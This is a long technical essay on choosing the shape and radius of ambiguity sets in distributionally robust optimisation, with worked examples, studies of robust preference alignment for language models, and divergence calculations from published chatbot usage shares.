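With a ball over individual results, the original model has the lower worst case at every radius below 25.3, even though the steadier model is better after the doubling. If the ball is over the mix instead, the choice switches at a radius of 0.017. The earlier discussion of how the radius selects one model or the other depended on using a ball over the mix.

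Hu and colleagues point out that a developer who picks settings by their worst-case failure rate on validation data will therefore end up with the settings that have the lowest ordinary failure rate.

### Smooth losses and structured sets

Developers usually train on a smooth substitute for the failure count, called a surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss. The radius does affect a model trained this way, but Hu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the effect is useful.

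One result concerns the ideal case, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any classifier. For the common surrogate losses, robust training still produces the classifier with the fewest errors on the base distribution. If the classifier instead predicted the less likely answer for some input, the worst-case weights would have to favour that answer. But the model's loss is higher on the other answer, so moving weight back to it would raise the expected loss without raising the divergence, which means the weights could not have been the worst case.

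The other reason applies to finite data and restricted models. For binary classification, any solution of robust training is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that penalises large errors more heavily, as the exponential loss does compared with the logistic loss. The steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers and mislabelled examples, and it does not generally reduce failure rates under shift. In regression, the same loss is usually used for training and testing, so robust training can make the model more robust, though outliers are still a problem.

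The proofs hold only if the set can reweight every example separately. Hu and colleagues therefore propose that the user sort the data into groups and use a set in which only the groups' shares can change. In the running example, that set is the ball over the mix.

They compared ordinary, robust and group-based training on eight datasets, with groups based on class labels and, in four cases, on finer subcategories. The KL radius was 0.5, about 11 times the shift in the running example. They scored each model by its worst-case failure rate over changes in the groups' shares. Group-based training beat ordinary training in 11 of the 12 comparisons, while standard robust training did so in only two. On a letter-recognition task, group-based training cut the worst-case failure rate from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary failure rate from 14.3% to 19.3%.

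The score used the same groups and radius as the group-based training, which gave that method a clear advantage. The poor results of standard robust training are more informative. It had a higher ordinary failure rate than ordinary training in all 12 comparisons but usually gave no protection.

### Balls over inputs only

Group-based sets require the developer to name the groups in advance. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, avoid this by letting the distribution of inputs change freely while the relation of outcomes to inputs stays fixed. The size of the set is a fraction $\alpha$, the smallest share of the data that a subpopulation can have and still receive protection. If $\bar\ell(x)$ is the average loss at input $x$, the worst case is

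$$\max_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\,\bar\ell(X)=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\max\big(\bar\ell(X)-\eta,\,0\big)\Big\}.$$

A set over individual results has the same formula, with the loss itself in place of its average. In the running example, the input-only worst case is 5.6% at $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and 20% at $\alpha=\tfrac1{10}$, as found earlier for the worst half and the worst tenth of requests. Over individual results, the worst cases are 7.6% and 38%, because the worst subset can then contain every failure.

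A simulation by Duchi and colleagues shows the problem with a set that covers individual results. They fitted a line through the origin to data in which 85% of the points lay on the right and were very noisy, while the other 15% lay on the left and followed a different slope without noise. Ordinary training fitted the majority and did badly on the left. The worst case over individual results consisted mostly of noisy points on the right, which no line could have predicted. Only the worst case restricted to changes in the inputs picked out the neglected group on the left.

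The method has to estimate the average loss at each input, and most inputs occur only once. Duchi and colleagues assume that the average changes gradually from one input to the next, so the method can pool neighbouring examples. A smoothness constant limits how quickly the average may change. If the constant is zero, the method becomes ordinary training, and if it is infinite, the method becomes robust training over individual results. The developer therefore has to choose this constant as well as $\alpha$. Duchi and colleagues selected it on held-out data or tried a range of values in their experiments.

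In one experiment, linear models were trained on 1,500 red wines to predict quality scores from chemical measurements, then tested on white wines. The input-only method had lower error than both ordinary training and robust training over individual results, for white wines as a whole and for the worst subgroups of every size tested, over smoothness constants from 0.1 to 300. White wines are not a subpopulation of red ones, and the relation between chemistry and quality probably differs too, so the method worked outside its assumptions. However, the experiment covers only one shift, from red wines to white.

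The results on predicting reoffending agree with Hu and colleagues' theorem. Duchi and colleagues split the test data in seven ways, for example by sex or ethnicity, and recorded the failure rate of the worse group in each split. Ordinary training failed on about 38% of the worse group in most splits. One version of robust training over individual results was worse by 4 to 11 percentage points. With the better of the two smoothness constants reported, the input-only method improved on ordinary training by 1.1 to 2.6 points in six splits and was 0.4 points worse in the seventh. In a regression task, predicting how similar people judge two words to be, however, robust training over individual results nearly halved the error on the hardest word pairs, and the input-only method reduced it further.

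### Shifts that an input-only ball leaves out

An input-only ball excludes every conditional shift, however large the ball is. Suppose the share of hard requests stays at 10%, but the model fails on 38% of them instead of 20%. The overall failure rate is again 5.6%. This shift has a chi-square divergence of only 0.020 when measured on individual results, yet no input-only ball contains it.

Conditional shifts, which change how outcomes depend on inputs, appear to be common. Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, assembled and studied a collection of natural shifts in tabular data called WhyShift. To separate conditional shifts from shifts in the inputs, they compared a model's losses on inputs that both populations share, where any difference must come from how outcomes depend on inputs. Conditional shifts were the most common kind.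 Robust methods gave no consistent improvement over well-tuned standard ones, which matches the later TableShift comparison.

This finding weakens the case for input-only balls in the settings where data most often comes as tables of records. Income, health insurance and reoffending depend on circumstances that the tables omit. The case is stronger where people label the input by looking at it, as when annotators judge the similarity of two words, because the relation between input and label then changes little from place to place.

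Duchi and colleagues address this problem with an intermediate set. The developer sets a limit on how far hidden variables could move the average loss at any given input. A limit of zero gives the input-only set, and removing the limit gives the set over individual results. The example above would need a limit of at least 18 percentage points for hard requests. In simulations with a hidden variable, allowing for larger hidden effects lowered the worst-case loss when the actual effects were large. This set has a more realistic shape, but the developer has to judge the limit as well as the radius.

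### Several radii instead of one

Wasserstein balls have their own version of the problem. One radius limits the total movement of probability, and the worst case can spend all of it in the region that matters most to the decision. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the outcomes into regions $A_1,\dots,A_m$ and give each its own budget. A distribution belongs to the set if some plan $\gamma$ for moving probability satisfies

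$$\int_{A_k\times\Xi} d(z,z')\,d\gamma(z,z')\le r_k\quad\text{for every region } k,$$

where $\Xi$ is the space of all outcomes. Each budget limits what leaves a region and places no limit on what arrives, so the worst case can still move probability from several regions to the same place.

The test used a simulated city, a strip ten units long and one wide, with two fire stations that each serve a small rectangle. The planner sees the locations of 100 past incidents and wants each station close to the incidents in its rectangle. At 70% confidence, the single radius was 0.319 and the three regional radii were 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. The regional radii add up to 0.404, more than the single radius, but the worst-case distribution cannot use the whole total in one region. In 100 trials, the set with three radii led to a lower objective value under the true distribution 93 times for one station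 and 68 times for the other.

Papagoudis and Boskos tested the regional sets under favorable conditions. They calibrated both kinds of set by simulating from a family of distributions that included the true one, and each station's cost depended on only a small part of the city. The regional sets have no finite-sample guarantee yet. Choosing several radii is also harder than choosing one, since many combinations give the same coverage. Papagoudis and Boskos fix the proportions between the radii by averaging the smallest budgets that cover simulated samples, then scale all the radii together until the set reaches the desired confidence. All of this concerns sampling error. For distribution shift, the developer would have to specify how far the distribution might move in each region.

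### Reshaping the ball with held-out data

Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use data to determine the set's shape. They start from a forecast, which is a full probability distribution for a single number, such as the length of a power cut. For each held-out case, they record the probability the forecast gave to values no larger than the actual one. If the forecast is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

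Suppose 20% of power cuts last longer than the forecast's 90th percentile. The forecast then gives long cuts too little probability, and its 90th percentile is really the 80th. The correction, called diagnostic transport, moves the forecast's 80th percentile up to the value where its 90th used to be, and adjusts every other percentile in the same way. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution and $G$ that of the recorded probabilities, the correction sends each value $y$ to

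$$T(y)=F^{-1}\big(G^{-1}(F(y))\big).$$

The method applies the correction $T$ to every distribution in the Wasserstein ball, which moves the centre and changes how far the other distributions are from it. Where $T$ stretches the scale, the same radius allows distributions farther from the centre.

An example by Zhou and colleagues isolates the effect of shape. A buyer orders between 0 and 1 units at a cost of 1 per unit, and each unit of shortage costs 20. The example compares the standard ball with a particular reshaped ball, both centred on a demand of 0.8 with a radius of 0.015. With the standard ball, the buyer orders the maximum of 1, and the worst-case cost is 1. With the reshaped ball, the buyer orders 0.9, and the worst-case cost is 0.96.

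The radius still has to cover the error in the correction. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the reshaped set contains the true distribution if

$$r=\Delta\left[g_n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2m}}\right],$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of possible outcomes, $m$ the number of scenarios drawn from the forecast, and $g_n$ a bound on the error in the estimate of $G$ that holds with probability at least $1-\alpha/2$. For outcomes between 0 and 48 hours, 10,000 scenarios, 90% confidence and a curve accurate to within 0.05, the radius is about 3 hours. It shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Refitting a model of the wrong form instead leaves a minimum radius that more data cannot remove, as with the parametric Bayesian sets.

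Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with a normal model that was wrong in four different ways, using between 100 and 6,400 held-out cases. When the population had only shifted sideways, refitting the model did about as well as diagnostic transport with enough held-out cases. When the spread varied with the context, or the outcomes were skewed or had a rare upper tail, diagnostic transport led to better decisions. Compared with using a standard ball around the corrected forecast, changing the distances as well helped most when 8% of outcomes came from a separate group of very high values.

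They then replayed monthly planning decisions for an electric utility in Indianapolis from 2017 to 2024. They used a weighted sample of 6,624 records and based each decision only on earlier data. The corrected methods had lower and steadier regret over most of the period, including for severe power cuts. Reshaping the ball did about as well as correcting the centre alone, or somewhat better, so most of the improvement seems to come from a better base distribution and a smaller part from the shape.

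The power-cut study tests the method on real shifts, since conditions changed over the years. But the corrections came from earlier months, so a sudden change would make them out of date. The theorem does not apply to the study's radii because they came from a rule of thumb, which the utility could adjust each month to cover about 90% of recent losses. The method also needs an outcome measured on a continuous scale, because if the outcome is only success or failure, the method can change only the failure rate.

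### The case for simple balls

Defenders of simple balls reply that structure is also an assumption and can be wrong. In the running example, suppose the hard share doubles and the model also begins to fail on 38% of hard requests, perhaps because the new ones are harder than the old. The failure rate is then 9.2%, whereas a developer who relied on the ball over the mix expected at most 5.6%.

The simple ball's limit of 10.2% still holds in this case, even though the full shift has a divergence of 0.192 and so lies outside the ball. The worst case depends only on how far the overall failure rate moves, and a change from 3.8% to 9.2% has a divergence of 0.080. The limit therefore covers many shifts that are larger than the radius, whatever their cause, which is useful for a stress test.

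A wrong grouping can also reduce accuracy in practice. Kim and colleagues' method lost accuracy in moving from Massachusetts to Michigan when it estimated the groups from the data, but not when it was given the true groups. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the structure must come from the user's knowledge of likely shifts and cannot be inferred from the data.

A possible compromise is to make the assumption adjustable. Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from outside knowledge about which combinations of inputs predict the outcome. When defining the worst case, they penalize moving inputs in those directions more heavily, and they use the data to give less weight to knowledge that appears misleading. Their results for future populations still assume that the same combinations will remain predictive.

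The defence works for evaluating a finished model, where a cautious upper limit can be useful. It does not justify using simple f-divergence balls to choose between classifiers by failure rate, because a larger radius makes the reported figure more conservative without making the steadier model any more likely to be chosen.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

The experiments so far don't establish which shape works better. Hu and colleagues tested their method on the shifts it was designed for, the wine test uses one pair of populations, the fire stations are simulated, and the power-cut data come from one utility.

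A better test would use many natural shifts with labelled data from both the training and deployment distributions. For each shift, researchers would set the groups, the smoothness constant and the radius using only earlier shifts. They would then check how often each set's worst-case loss exceeded the actual loss, by how much, and whether the model it selected did better in deployment than the ordinarily trained model. A better-shaped set's worst-case loss should exceed the actual loss as often as a simple ball's does, but by less. Researchers would have to report covariate and conditional shifts separately, since sets that vary only the input distribution could do well on the first kind and fail on the second.

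The main obstacle is again that there are too few independent shifts. Even the 7,650 shifts that Zeng and colleagues used come from only about 50 places.

A developer can partly answer this from their own records. For each past shift, they can apply the old failure rate for each kind of request to the new mix, then compare the predicted overall failure rate with the actual one. If the failure rate rose from 3.8% to 9.2% while the hard share doubled, the change in mix explains only 1.8 points of the 5.4-point rise, and a ball over the mix would have been the wrong shape at any reasonable radius. If the change in mix explained nearly all of the rise in shift after shift, the simple ball's extra 4.6 points of caution would be hard to justify.

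## Do the deployment shifts of general-purpose models have a measurable size?

A ball over the mix of requests suits a model with a fixed job, whose developer can name the kinds of request in advance and count them. A general-purpose model, such as a chatbot or an agent, accepts whatever its users write. A developer needs a base distribution, a distance and a time horizon to state a radius for a general-purpose model.

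The size of a deployment shift depends on the base distribution it is measured from and the time horizon. The base could be the model's pretraining text, its fine-tuning examples, or last month's requests, but only the requests are a sample of deployment. The horizon matters because the mix of requests may change little by next month but a lot by next year.

The developer also has to decide whether one observation is a request or a whole conversation. In the running example, doubling the hard share produces a chi-square shift of 0.111 and a KL shift of 0.044 per request. If each conversation consists of ten independent requests, the KL shift per conversation is ten times as large, 0.44, and the chi-square shift compounds to $1.111^{10}-1=1.87$. If each conversation is either all hard or all ordinary, both shifts are the same per conversation as per request.

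### Radii in language-model training

Robust training of language models mostly concerns preference data, which record which of two answers people like better. Developers use these data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and in a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts a Wasserstein or KL ball around the distribution of preference examples. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses total variation or chi-square. In both, the user supplies the radius. The second paper defines the chi-square divergence with a factor of one half, so the shift in the running example would need a radius of 0.056.

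That method also finds the worst-case weights separately within each small batch of training examples, which weakens the protection. If 10% of examples are hard and each batch has eight examples, 43% of batches contain no hard examples, so reweighting those batches can't give hard examples more weight. More generally, the worst-case loss averaged over random batches is never higher than the worst-case loss over the whole dataset at the same radius. Developers who report the same radius but use different batch sizes have therefore trained for different amounts of shift.

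Some of these radii limit how much the labels can change but assume that the requests stay the same. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and Liu, 2026) considers people who rank lists of answers, sometimes inconsistently. It allows the distribution of rankings for each list to vary within a total variation ball. With one observed ranking and a radius of 0.1, the worst case keeps 90% of the probability on that ranking and moves 10% to the ranking that is least likely under the model. This radius is easy to interpret, and a developer could estimate it roughly by asking several people to rank the same list. It would not protect against a change in what users ask about.

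*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) has the most explicit selection rule. The experiments disturb the source of preference judgments by a known amount, then choose the radius with the lowest validation loss over the more severe half of the disturbances. Training with the chosen radius gave a lower worst-case loss than ordinary training in all ten paired runs at every level of disturbance, but a higher loss when the judgments were undisturbed. The procedure selects a separate radius for each level, so it requires knowing the size of the disturbance. The paper calls the result "not a deployment-time rule" and suggests that users rely on validation performance, disagreement between annotators or their tolerance for risk.

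A single radius may also not be enough. *TPO* (2026) considers changes at three levels (preference labels, prompts and group weights) and gives each group its own radius for label changes. This improves the shape of the set, but the user must justify more numbers.

None of these selection rules uses deployment traffic, and this literature seems to contain no comparison of a training radius with measured changes in use. One reason is that, as *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) points out, preference data come from the base distribution, so the developer has no samples from any other distribution in the ball. Another is that the ball is meant to cover very different shifts at once, and no single number is likely to fit them all. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists demographic, linguistic,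 geographic and temporal shifts in preferences as the purpose of robust DPO.

### Two years of ChatGPT requests

Companies publish some usage figures that allow a rough measurement. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort about 1.1 million messages to the chatbot into seven topics. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages and technical help from 12% to 5%. Seeking information rose from 14% to 24% and multimedia from 2% to 7%, while practical guidance stayed at 29%. With the remaining topics pooled, the chi-square divergence between the two years' topic shares is 0.30, the KL divergence 0.13 and the total variation 0.19.

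OpenAI has since released a longer series built with the same classifier instructions and a million messages a month. Rijo (2026) reports the shares below in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The last column gives each topic's contribution to the chi-square divergence.

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Part of chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | 0.047 |
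| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | 0.002 |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% | 0.059 |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% | 0.231 |
| Everything else | 24.3% | 37.1% | 0.067 |

The chi-square divergence totals 0.41, nearly four times the shift in the running example. More than half of it comes from multimedia, because that topic started from a small share. Small starting shares also make chi-square sensitive to rounding. In the earlier comparison, a multimedia share reported as 2% could have been between 1.5% and 2.5%, which puts the divergence between about 0.26 and 0.37.

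The same arithmetic works for other published splits.

| Shift | Chi-square | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT topics, July 2024 to July 2025 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ChatGPT topics, July 2024 to September 2026 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| ChatGPT, work or not, July 2024 to September 2026 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| ChatGPT, three age groups, July 2024 to September 2026 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
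| Running example | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The third row reflects a fall in work-related requests from 51.6% to 32.2%. The fourth reflects a smaller share of requests from people aged 18 to 24 and a larger share from those over 65. It treats everyone between those ages as one group.

By the data-processing inequality, each number is a lower bound on the divergence between the full distributions of requests. The bound is probably loose. For example, topic shares do not record the language of a request, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English. Finer categories, such as the 165 work activities in OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), can raise the measured divergence but not lower it, and a developer has no criterion for when to stop subdividing.

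### What the numbers leave out

With a million messages a month, sampling error is negligible, and a change of method matters more. The older and newer series overlap in July 2024, when writing's share is 36% in the older series and 34.1% in the newer one, with similar gaps in other topics. The series do not match exactly because OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample, as Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. The chi-square divergence between the two series for that month is 0.011, so a radius much below 0.01 would be smaller than the difference between two published measurements of the same month.

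The shares also describe the use of a product, but the developer wants to know about the use of a model. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex, and notes that the figures probably understate business and technical use. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help may have fallen because programmers moved to coding agents and to OpenAI's programming interface. If the same model serves those products too, part of the measured shift is work moving between products rather than a change in what the model is used for. Anthropic (2026) similarly reports, in the March edition of its Economic Index, a series on the use of its Claude models, that coding tasks continued to move from the Claude chat product to automated use through the programming interface.

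Differences between products can be much larger than changes over time. Programming made up 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied, while coding made up 36% of the Claude sample in Anthropic's September 2025 report. The categories do not match exactly, but taken at face value, a change from 4.2% to 36% is a chi-square shift of 2.5, six times the change in ChatGPT topics over more than two years. A developer who licenses a model to other companies may face a shift this large as soon as a contract starts.

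The mix of topics in the training data can also be far from the mix in the traffic. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on equal numbers of examples from each of the five rows in the topic table. The chi-square distance from that dataset to the requests of September 2026 is 0.36, almost as large as the shift since July 2024. Because the developer knows this gap, they can remove it by reweighting the examples and don't need a radius to cover it.

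Even an exact divergence would not determine how the failure rate changes. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests for technical help and 2% of everything else. The change in ChatGPT topics between July 2024 and September 2026 would lower its failure rate from 3.1% to 2.4%, while a ball of radius 0.41 over the topics allows a rise to 4.8%. If the weak topic is multimedia instead, the same change raises the failure rate from 2.2% to 2.7%, close to the ball's worst case of 2.9%. The developer can calculate the effect of the actual change in both cases from the topic shares, without a radius. Neither calculation accounts for conditional shifts within a topic, because usage shares don't show whether the answers were right.

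### From a year to a week

Suppose the developer needs a radius for one month and has only the yearly figure of 0.30. If the shares moved in a straight line, each month's change was a twelfth of the total. Chi-square grows with the square of the change, so the monthly shift was $0.30/144=0.002$. If the shares moved in independent random steps, the squared changes add up, and the monthly shift was $0.30/12=0.025$. The two answers differ by a factor of 12, and the developer cannot choose between them using only the shares at the start and end of the year.

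Extrapolating to longer periods is no more reliable. For the 26 months from July 2024 to September 2026, the random-step rule predicts 0.65 and the straight line predicts 1.4, but the measured value was 0.41. Either the change slowed after the first year or some of it reversed.

The mix can vary more within a month than these monthly averages show. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) used continuous daily samples for the first time and found that use of Claude follows the working week. Personal use is about 35% of conversations on weekdays and almost 50% at weekends, according to *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). These shares give a chi-square divergence from a weekday to a weekend of about 0.10, which is nearly as large as the shift in the running example and recurs every weekend.

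Use also shifts with the seasons. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* followed the ChatGPT conversations of 73,852 volunteers for a year and found that questions about schoolwork fall by half over winter break. If they normally make up 10% of conversations, the fall to 5% is a chi-square shift of 0.028, and the return to 10% is a shift of 0.053 because the base share is smaller. A developer who uses January as the baseline therefore gets a larger radius than one who uses December, though both compare the same two months.

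A rare topic can dominate the chi-square measurement for a day. According to the same account of Anthropic's report, tax conversations on 14 April, just before the American tax deadline, were at eight times their daily average in May. If their share of traffic also rose eightfold, from 0.23% to 1.8%, that alone would produce a chi-square shift of 0.11, although only 1.6% of the traffic would have moved. Total variation seems better for monitoring usage, because a developer can read it as the share of traffic that moved from one category to another.

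### Uses that did not exist before

Unlike predictable cycles, new products often create requests outside the old categories. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. A base built from an earlier chatbot's traffic contains no requests to buy something through a connected account, so the chi-square and KL divergences from that base are infinite if such requests make up any positive share of the new traffic.

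A developer could avoid the infinity by reserving a little probability in the base for uses nobody has seen yet, but the result then depends on the size of the reserve. Suppose new uses reach 5% of requests and the rest of the mix stays the same.

| Share reserved in the base | Chi-square | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% | 25 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| None | Infinite | Infinite | 0.05 |

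There is no better reason to choose a reserve of 0.1% than one of 0.01%, yet the choice changes the chi-square shift by a factor of ten. The total variation shift is 5% with either reserve. But if the total variation ball admits new outcomes, the worst case can fill that 5% with requests that the model always gets wrong. The worst-case failure rate for the original model in the running example would then be at least 8.6%, regardless of what the new requests were actually like.

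Broad categories can also hide new uses. OpenAI's classifier might label a purchase made through an agent as "other" or as seeking information, which already includes a category for products to buy. The measured divergence would then be finite and possibly small, even though the model's task had changed from describing a product to spending someone's money.

### Distances between texts

The Wasserstein distance stays finite when new requests appear, provided the developer can specify how far they are from old ones. For text, developers usually do this with an encoder, a model that turns each request into a list of numbers called an embedding. The distance between two requests is the distance between their embeddings. *TPO* builds its base distribution from preference examples embedded this way.

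The radius is then measured in the encoder's units. Many encoders scale every embedding to length one, so the distance between two requests is $\sqrt{2-2c}$, where $c$ is their cosine similarity. Suppose a typical ordinary request and a typical hard one have a similarity of 0.5 under one encoder and 0.9 under another. The distances are then 1 and 0.45. Doubling the share of hard requests is a shift of 0.10 with the first encoder and 0.045 with the second. A radius of 0.1 allows the original model's failure rate to rise by 1.8 points with the first encoder and by 4.0 points with the second. A developer who replaces the encoder therefore has to recalculate the radius.

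Rescaling can correct a uniform difference between encoders, but not a difference in which requests they place close together. Changing one digit in a request for a drug dose may barely move the embedding but completely change the right answer. Translating a request into another language may move the embedding a long way without changing the answer. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists this among the limits of robust DPO, noting that the transport cost "may not reflect human similarity". The problem is worse for agents, because identical instructions can lead to different outcomes depending on what is in the user's inbox, which is not part of the encoder's input unless the developer includes it.

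Whether small changes in wording matter is a separate, empirical question, and their effect is easy to measure badly. Suppose a developer writes four close variants of each test question. A model answers 97% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but it answers all five versions correctly for only 86% of the questions.

The drop of about 11 points mixes the effect of rewording with the effect of repeated tries. A model that generates its answers partly at random can fail on a second try at exactly the same question, without any shift. If a model had a 97% chance of success on every question and each try were independent, it would get all of five tries right 86% of the time. The consistency score could therefore fall this far even if rewording had no effect. Comparing single-try accuracy on the original questions with single-try accuracy on the variants would isolate the effect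 of rewording. Only that comparison matters for the radius, which is supposed to limit the average failure rate.

### Users who respond to the model

The standard formula uses the worst target distribution for a model the developer has already fixed, but it draws that distribution from the same set for every model. Users of a general-purpose model choose their requests partly by what it can do. Chatterji and colleagues saw multimedia requests spike in April 2025 after ChatGPT gained new image-generation tools, then settle at a higher level than before. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released another image model in April 2026.

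People also use the product differently as they gain experience with it. OpenAI found that users double the number of distinct tasks they have tried within six months of signing up. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the falling share of work requests mainly to changes within each cohort of users, and less to the arrival of new users, so the mix of requests would shift even if the user base stayed fixed.

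This feedback can turn an improvement into a higher failure rate. Suppose the developer of the original model halves its failure rate on hard requests, from 20% to 10%. On the old mix, the overall rate falls from 3.8% to 2.8%. Users notice, and hard requests grow from 10% to 30% of the total. The overall rate is now 4.4%, higher than before the improvement, though users are getting better answers to harder questions. The developer could not have estimated the size of this shift from past shifts under the old model, because the improvement caused it.

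People who search for failures respond to the model even more directly. An attacker tries a request, sees the result and tries another, so the distribution of attack requests depends on the model and on every repair the developer has made. Suppose attackers send 1% of requests and succeed 90% of the time. The total variation shift is at most 0.01, and the overall failure rate rises only from 3.8% to 4.7%, which could look acceptable. To assess this threat, the developer needs to know how much effort it takes to find a serious failure, which no distance between distributions measures.

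### A radius for next week

Despite these obstacles, the earlier recipes for measuring past shifts still have a modest use over short horizons. A developer who logs traffic can take the last four weeks of requests as the base, keep a fixed list of categories, and measure how far each new week has moved from the four before it. The developer can then use the past weekly shifts to estimate a radius for the coming week.

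The measurement requires little data by these companies' standards. With 24 topic labels and a million requests in each sample, sampling error adds only about 0.00005 to the measured chi-square divergence, though smaller samples or finer categories would increase the error.

A model that fails on 10% of multimedia requests and 2% of others has a failure rate of 2.7% on the topic mix of September 2026. With a radius of 0.025, the larger of the two monthly estimates, the worst-case failure rate is 3.1%. The developer can use this figure to decide how many human reviewers to have on call next month. It assumes that the failure rate within each topic stays the same, which the developer would have to check on a sample of graded answers.

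A year of weekly data gives about 50 shifts but only one winter break and one tax deadline, so the developer should compare holiday weeks with the same weeks a year earlier. After a product launch, the developer should not rely on the radius until a few weeks of new traffic have come in. The same applies after a rapid rise in unclassified requests, which may be the first sign of a new use.

Few people outside the companies can measure these shifts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few laboratories hold most of the data on real use, and that public datasets lean towards casual use. The company let three outside research groups design studies, while its own staff collected the data. Outsiders can calculate lower bounds on the shifts from published monthly shares, as above, but cannot check a company's weekly radius.

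### Testing on recent or simulated traffic

A developer with access to the logs can also skip the radius and, before releasing a new version, run it on a random sample of last week's requests and grade the answers. With 10,000 graded answers and a failure rate of 3.8%, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. This estimate needs no distance or encoder, and it covers kinds of request that nobody thought to list. It also reflects conditional shifts that have already happened, such as questions whose right answers have changed.

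The developer can reuse the same sample to ask what would happen under a different mix, by giving more weight to the requests that are expected to grow. The chi-square divergence has a practical role here, because it determines how much precision the reweighting costs. If $n$ requests come from $P$ and the developer weights them to represent $Q$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\chi^2(Q,P)}$$

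unweighted requests from $Q$. For the change in ChatGPT topics since July 2024, 10,000 requests would be worth about 7,100. For the change from 4.2% to 36% coding, they would be worth about 2,800, which is still enough for a reasonable estimate. For a use that the sample lacks, the divergence is infinite and the effective sample is zero, so the developer has to obtain new requests.

Recent conversations are also difficult to replay in full, because a user's second message replies to the old version's answer and may make no sense after the new version's. Replaying only opening requests avoids this but misses failures that build up over several turns. An agent also cannot safely repeat a real purchase. In these cases the developer can simulate the traffic, with another model playing the user and a test environment replacing the shop or inbox.

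Simulated users may be unrealistically clear or patient, so the developer needs to compare them with real ones, for example by training a classifier to tell simulated requests from real ones. If the best possible classifier is wrong with probability $e$ on a balanced mixture, the total variation distance between the two is $1-2e$, and a fixed model's failure rates on the two kinds of request cannot differ by more than that. A trained classifier may not be the best possible one, so its error rate gives only a lower bound on the distance. An error rate of 40%, for example, means the distance is at least 0.2, but it could be large enough to make the simulation a poor substitute for real users.

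A worst-case calculation covers every traffic mix in the ball, including mixes that a test leaves out. This is useful for small changes within known categories, where a developer can combine the two methods by using the test's failure rates by topic to compute the worst case within the weekly radius. For personal agents, new countries or a release that changes what people ask for, the choice of radius seems too arbitrary for the worst case to add much. Testing a personal agent on a few hundred simulated purchases would be more useful, even if the simulation is imperfect, because the developer can inspect and fix each failure before anyone's money is at stake.

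## What does a robustness claim say when its radius is arbitrary?

Developers often report robustness at a radius that nobody has justified. Written out in full, such a claim has the form

$$\text{for every } Q \text{ with } D(Q,P)\le r:\quad \mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell\le c.$$

In the running example, one such claim about the original model is that its failure rate is at most 5.6% for every mix of ordinary and hard requests within a chi-square divergence of 0.111 from the base. The claim is true for any radius $r$, even one picked at random, as long as the bound $c$ is at least the worst-case loss over the ball. With a radius of 0.001, the developer could truthfully state a better-sounding limit of 4.0% for the same model.

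To conclude from the worst-case calculation that the limit holds in deployment, the developer also needs to know that the target distribution lies within $r$ of the base, which the calculation cannot show. As with confidence radii, the limit can also hold for a distribution outside the ball, and *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that guaranteeing the limit never takes a larger radius than containing the true distribution does. A developer could therefore defend the limit by arguing directly that the loss in deployment will stay below $c$, but that argument does not use the radius.

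Even without a justification for the radius, the claim can also help explain a high failure rate in deployment. If the rate is 7%, then either the mix has moved by more than 0.111 or the model now fails more often on at least one kind of request.

All of this assumes that $c$ is an upper limit. For large neural networks, developers often look for the worst case with a search that may miss it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be less robust than first reported, even at the radius their developers had chosen.

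### Regularisation, comparison and assurance

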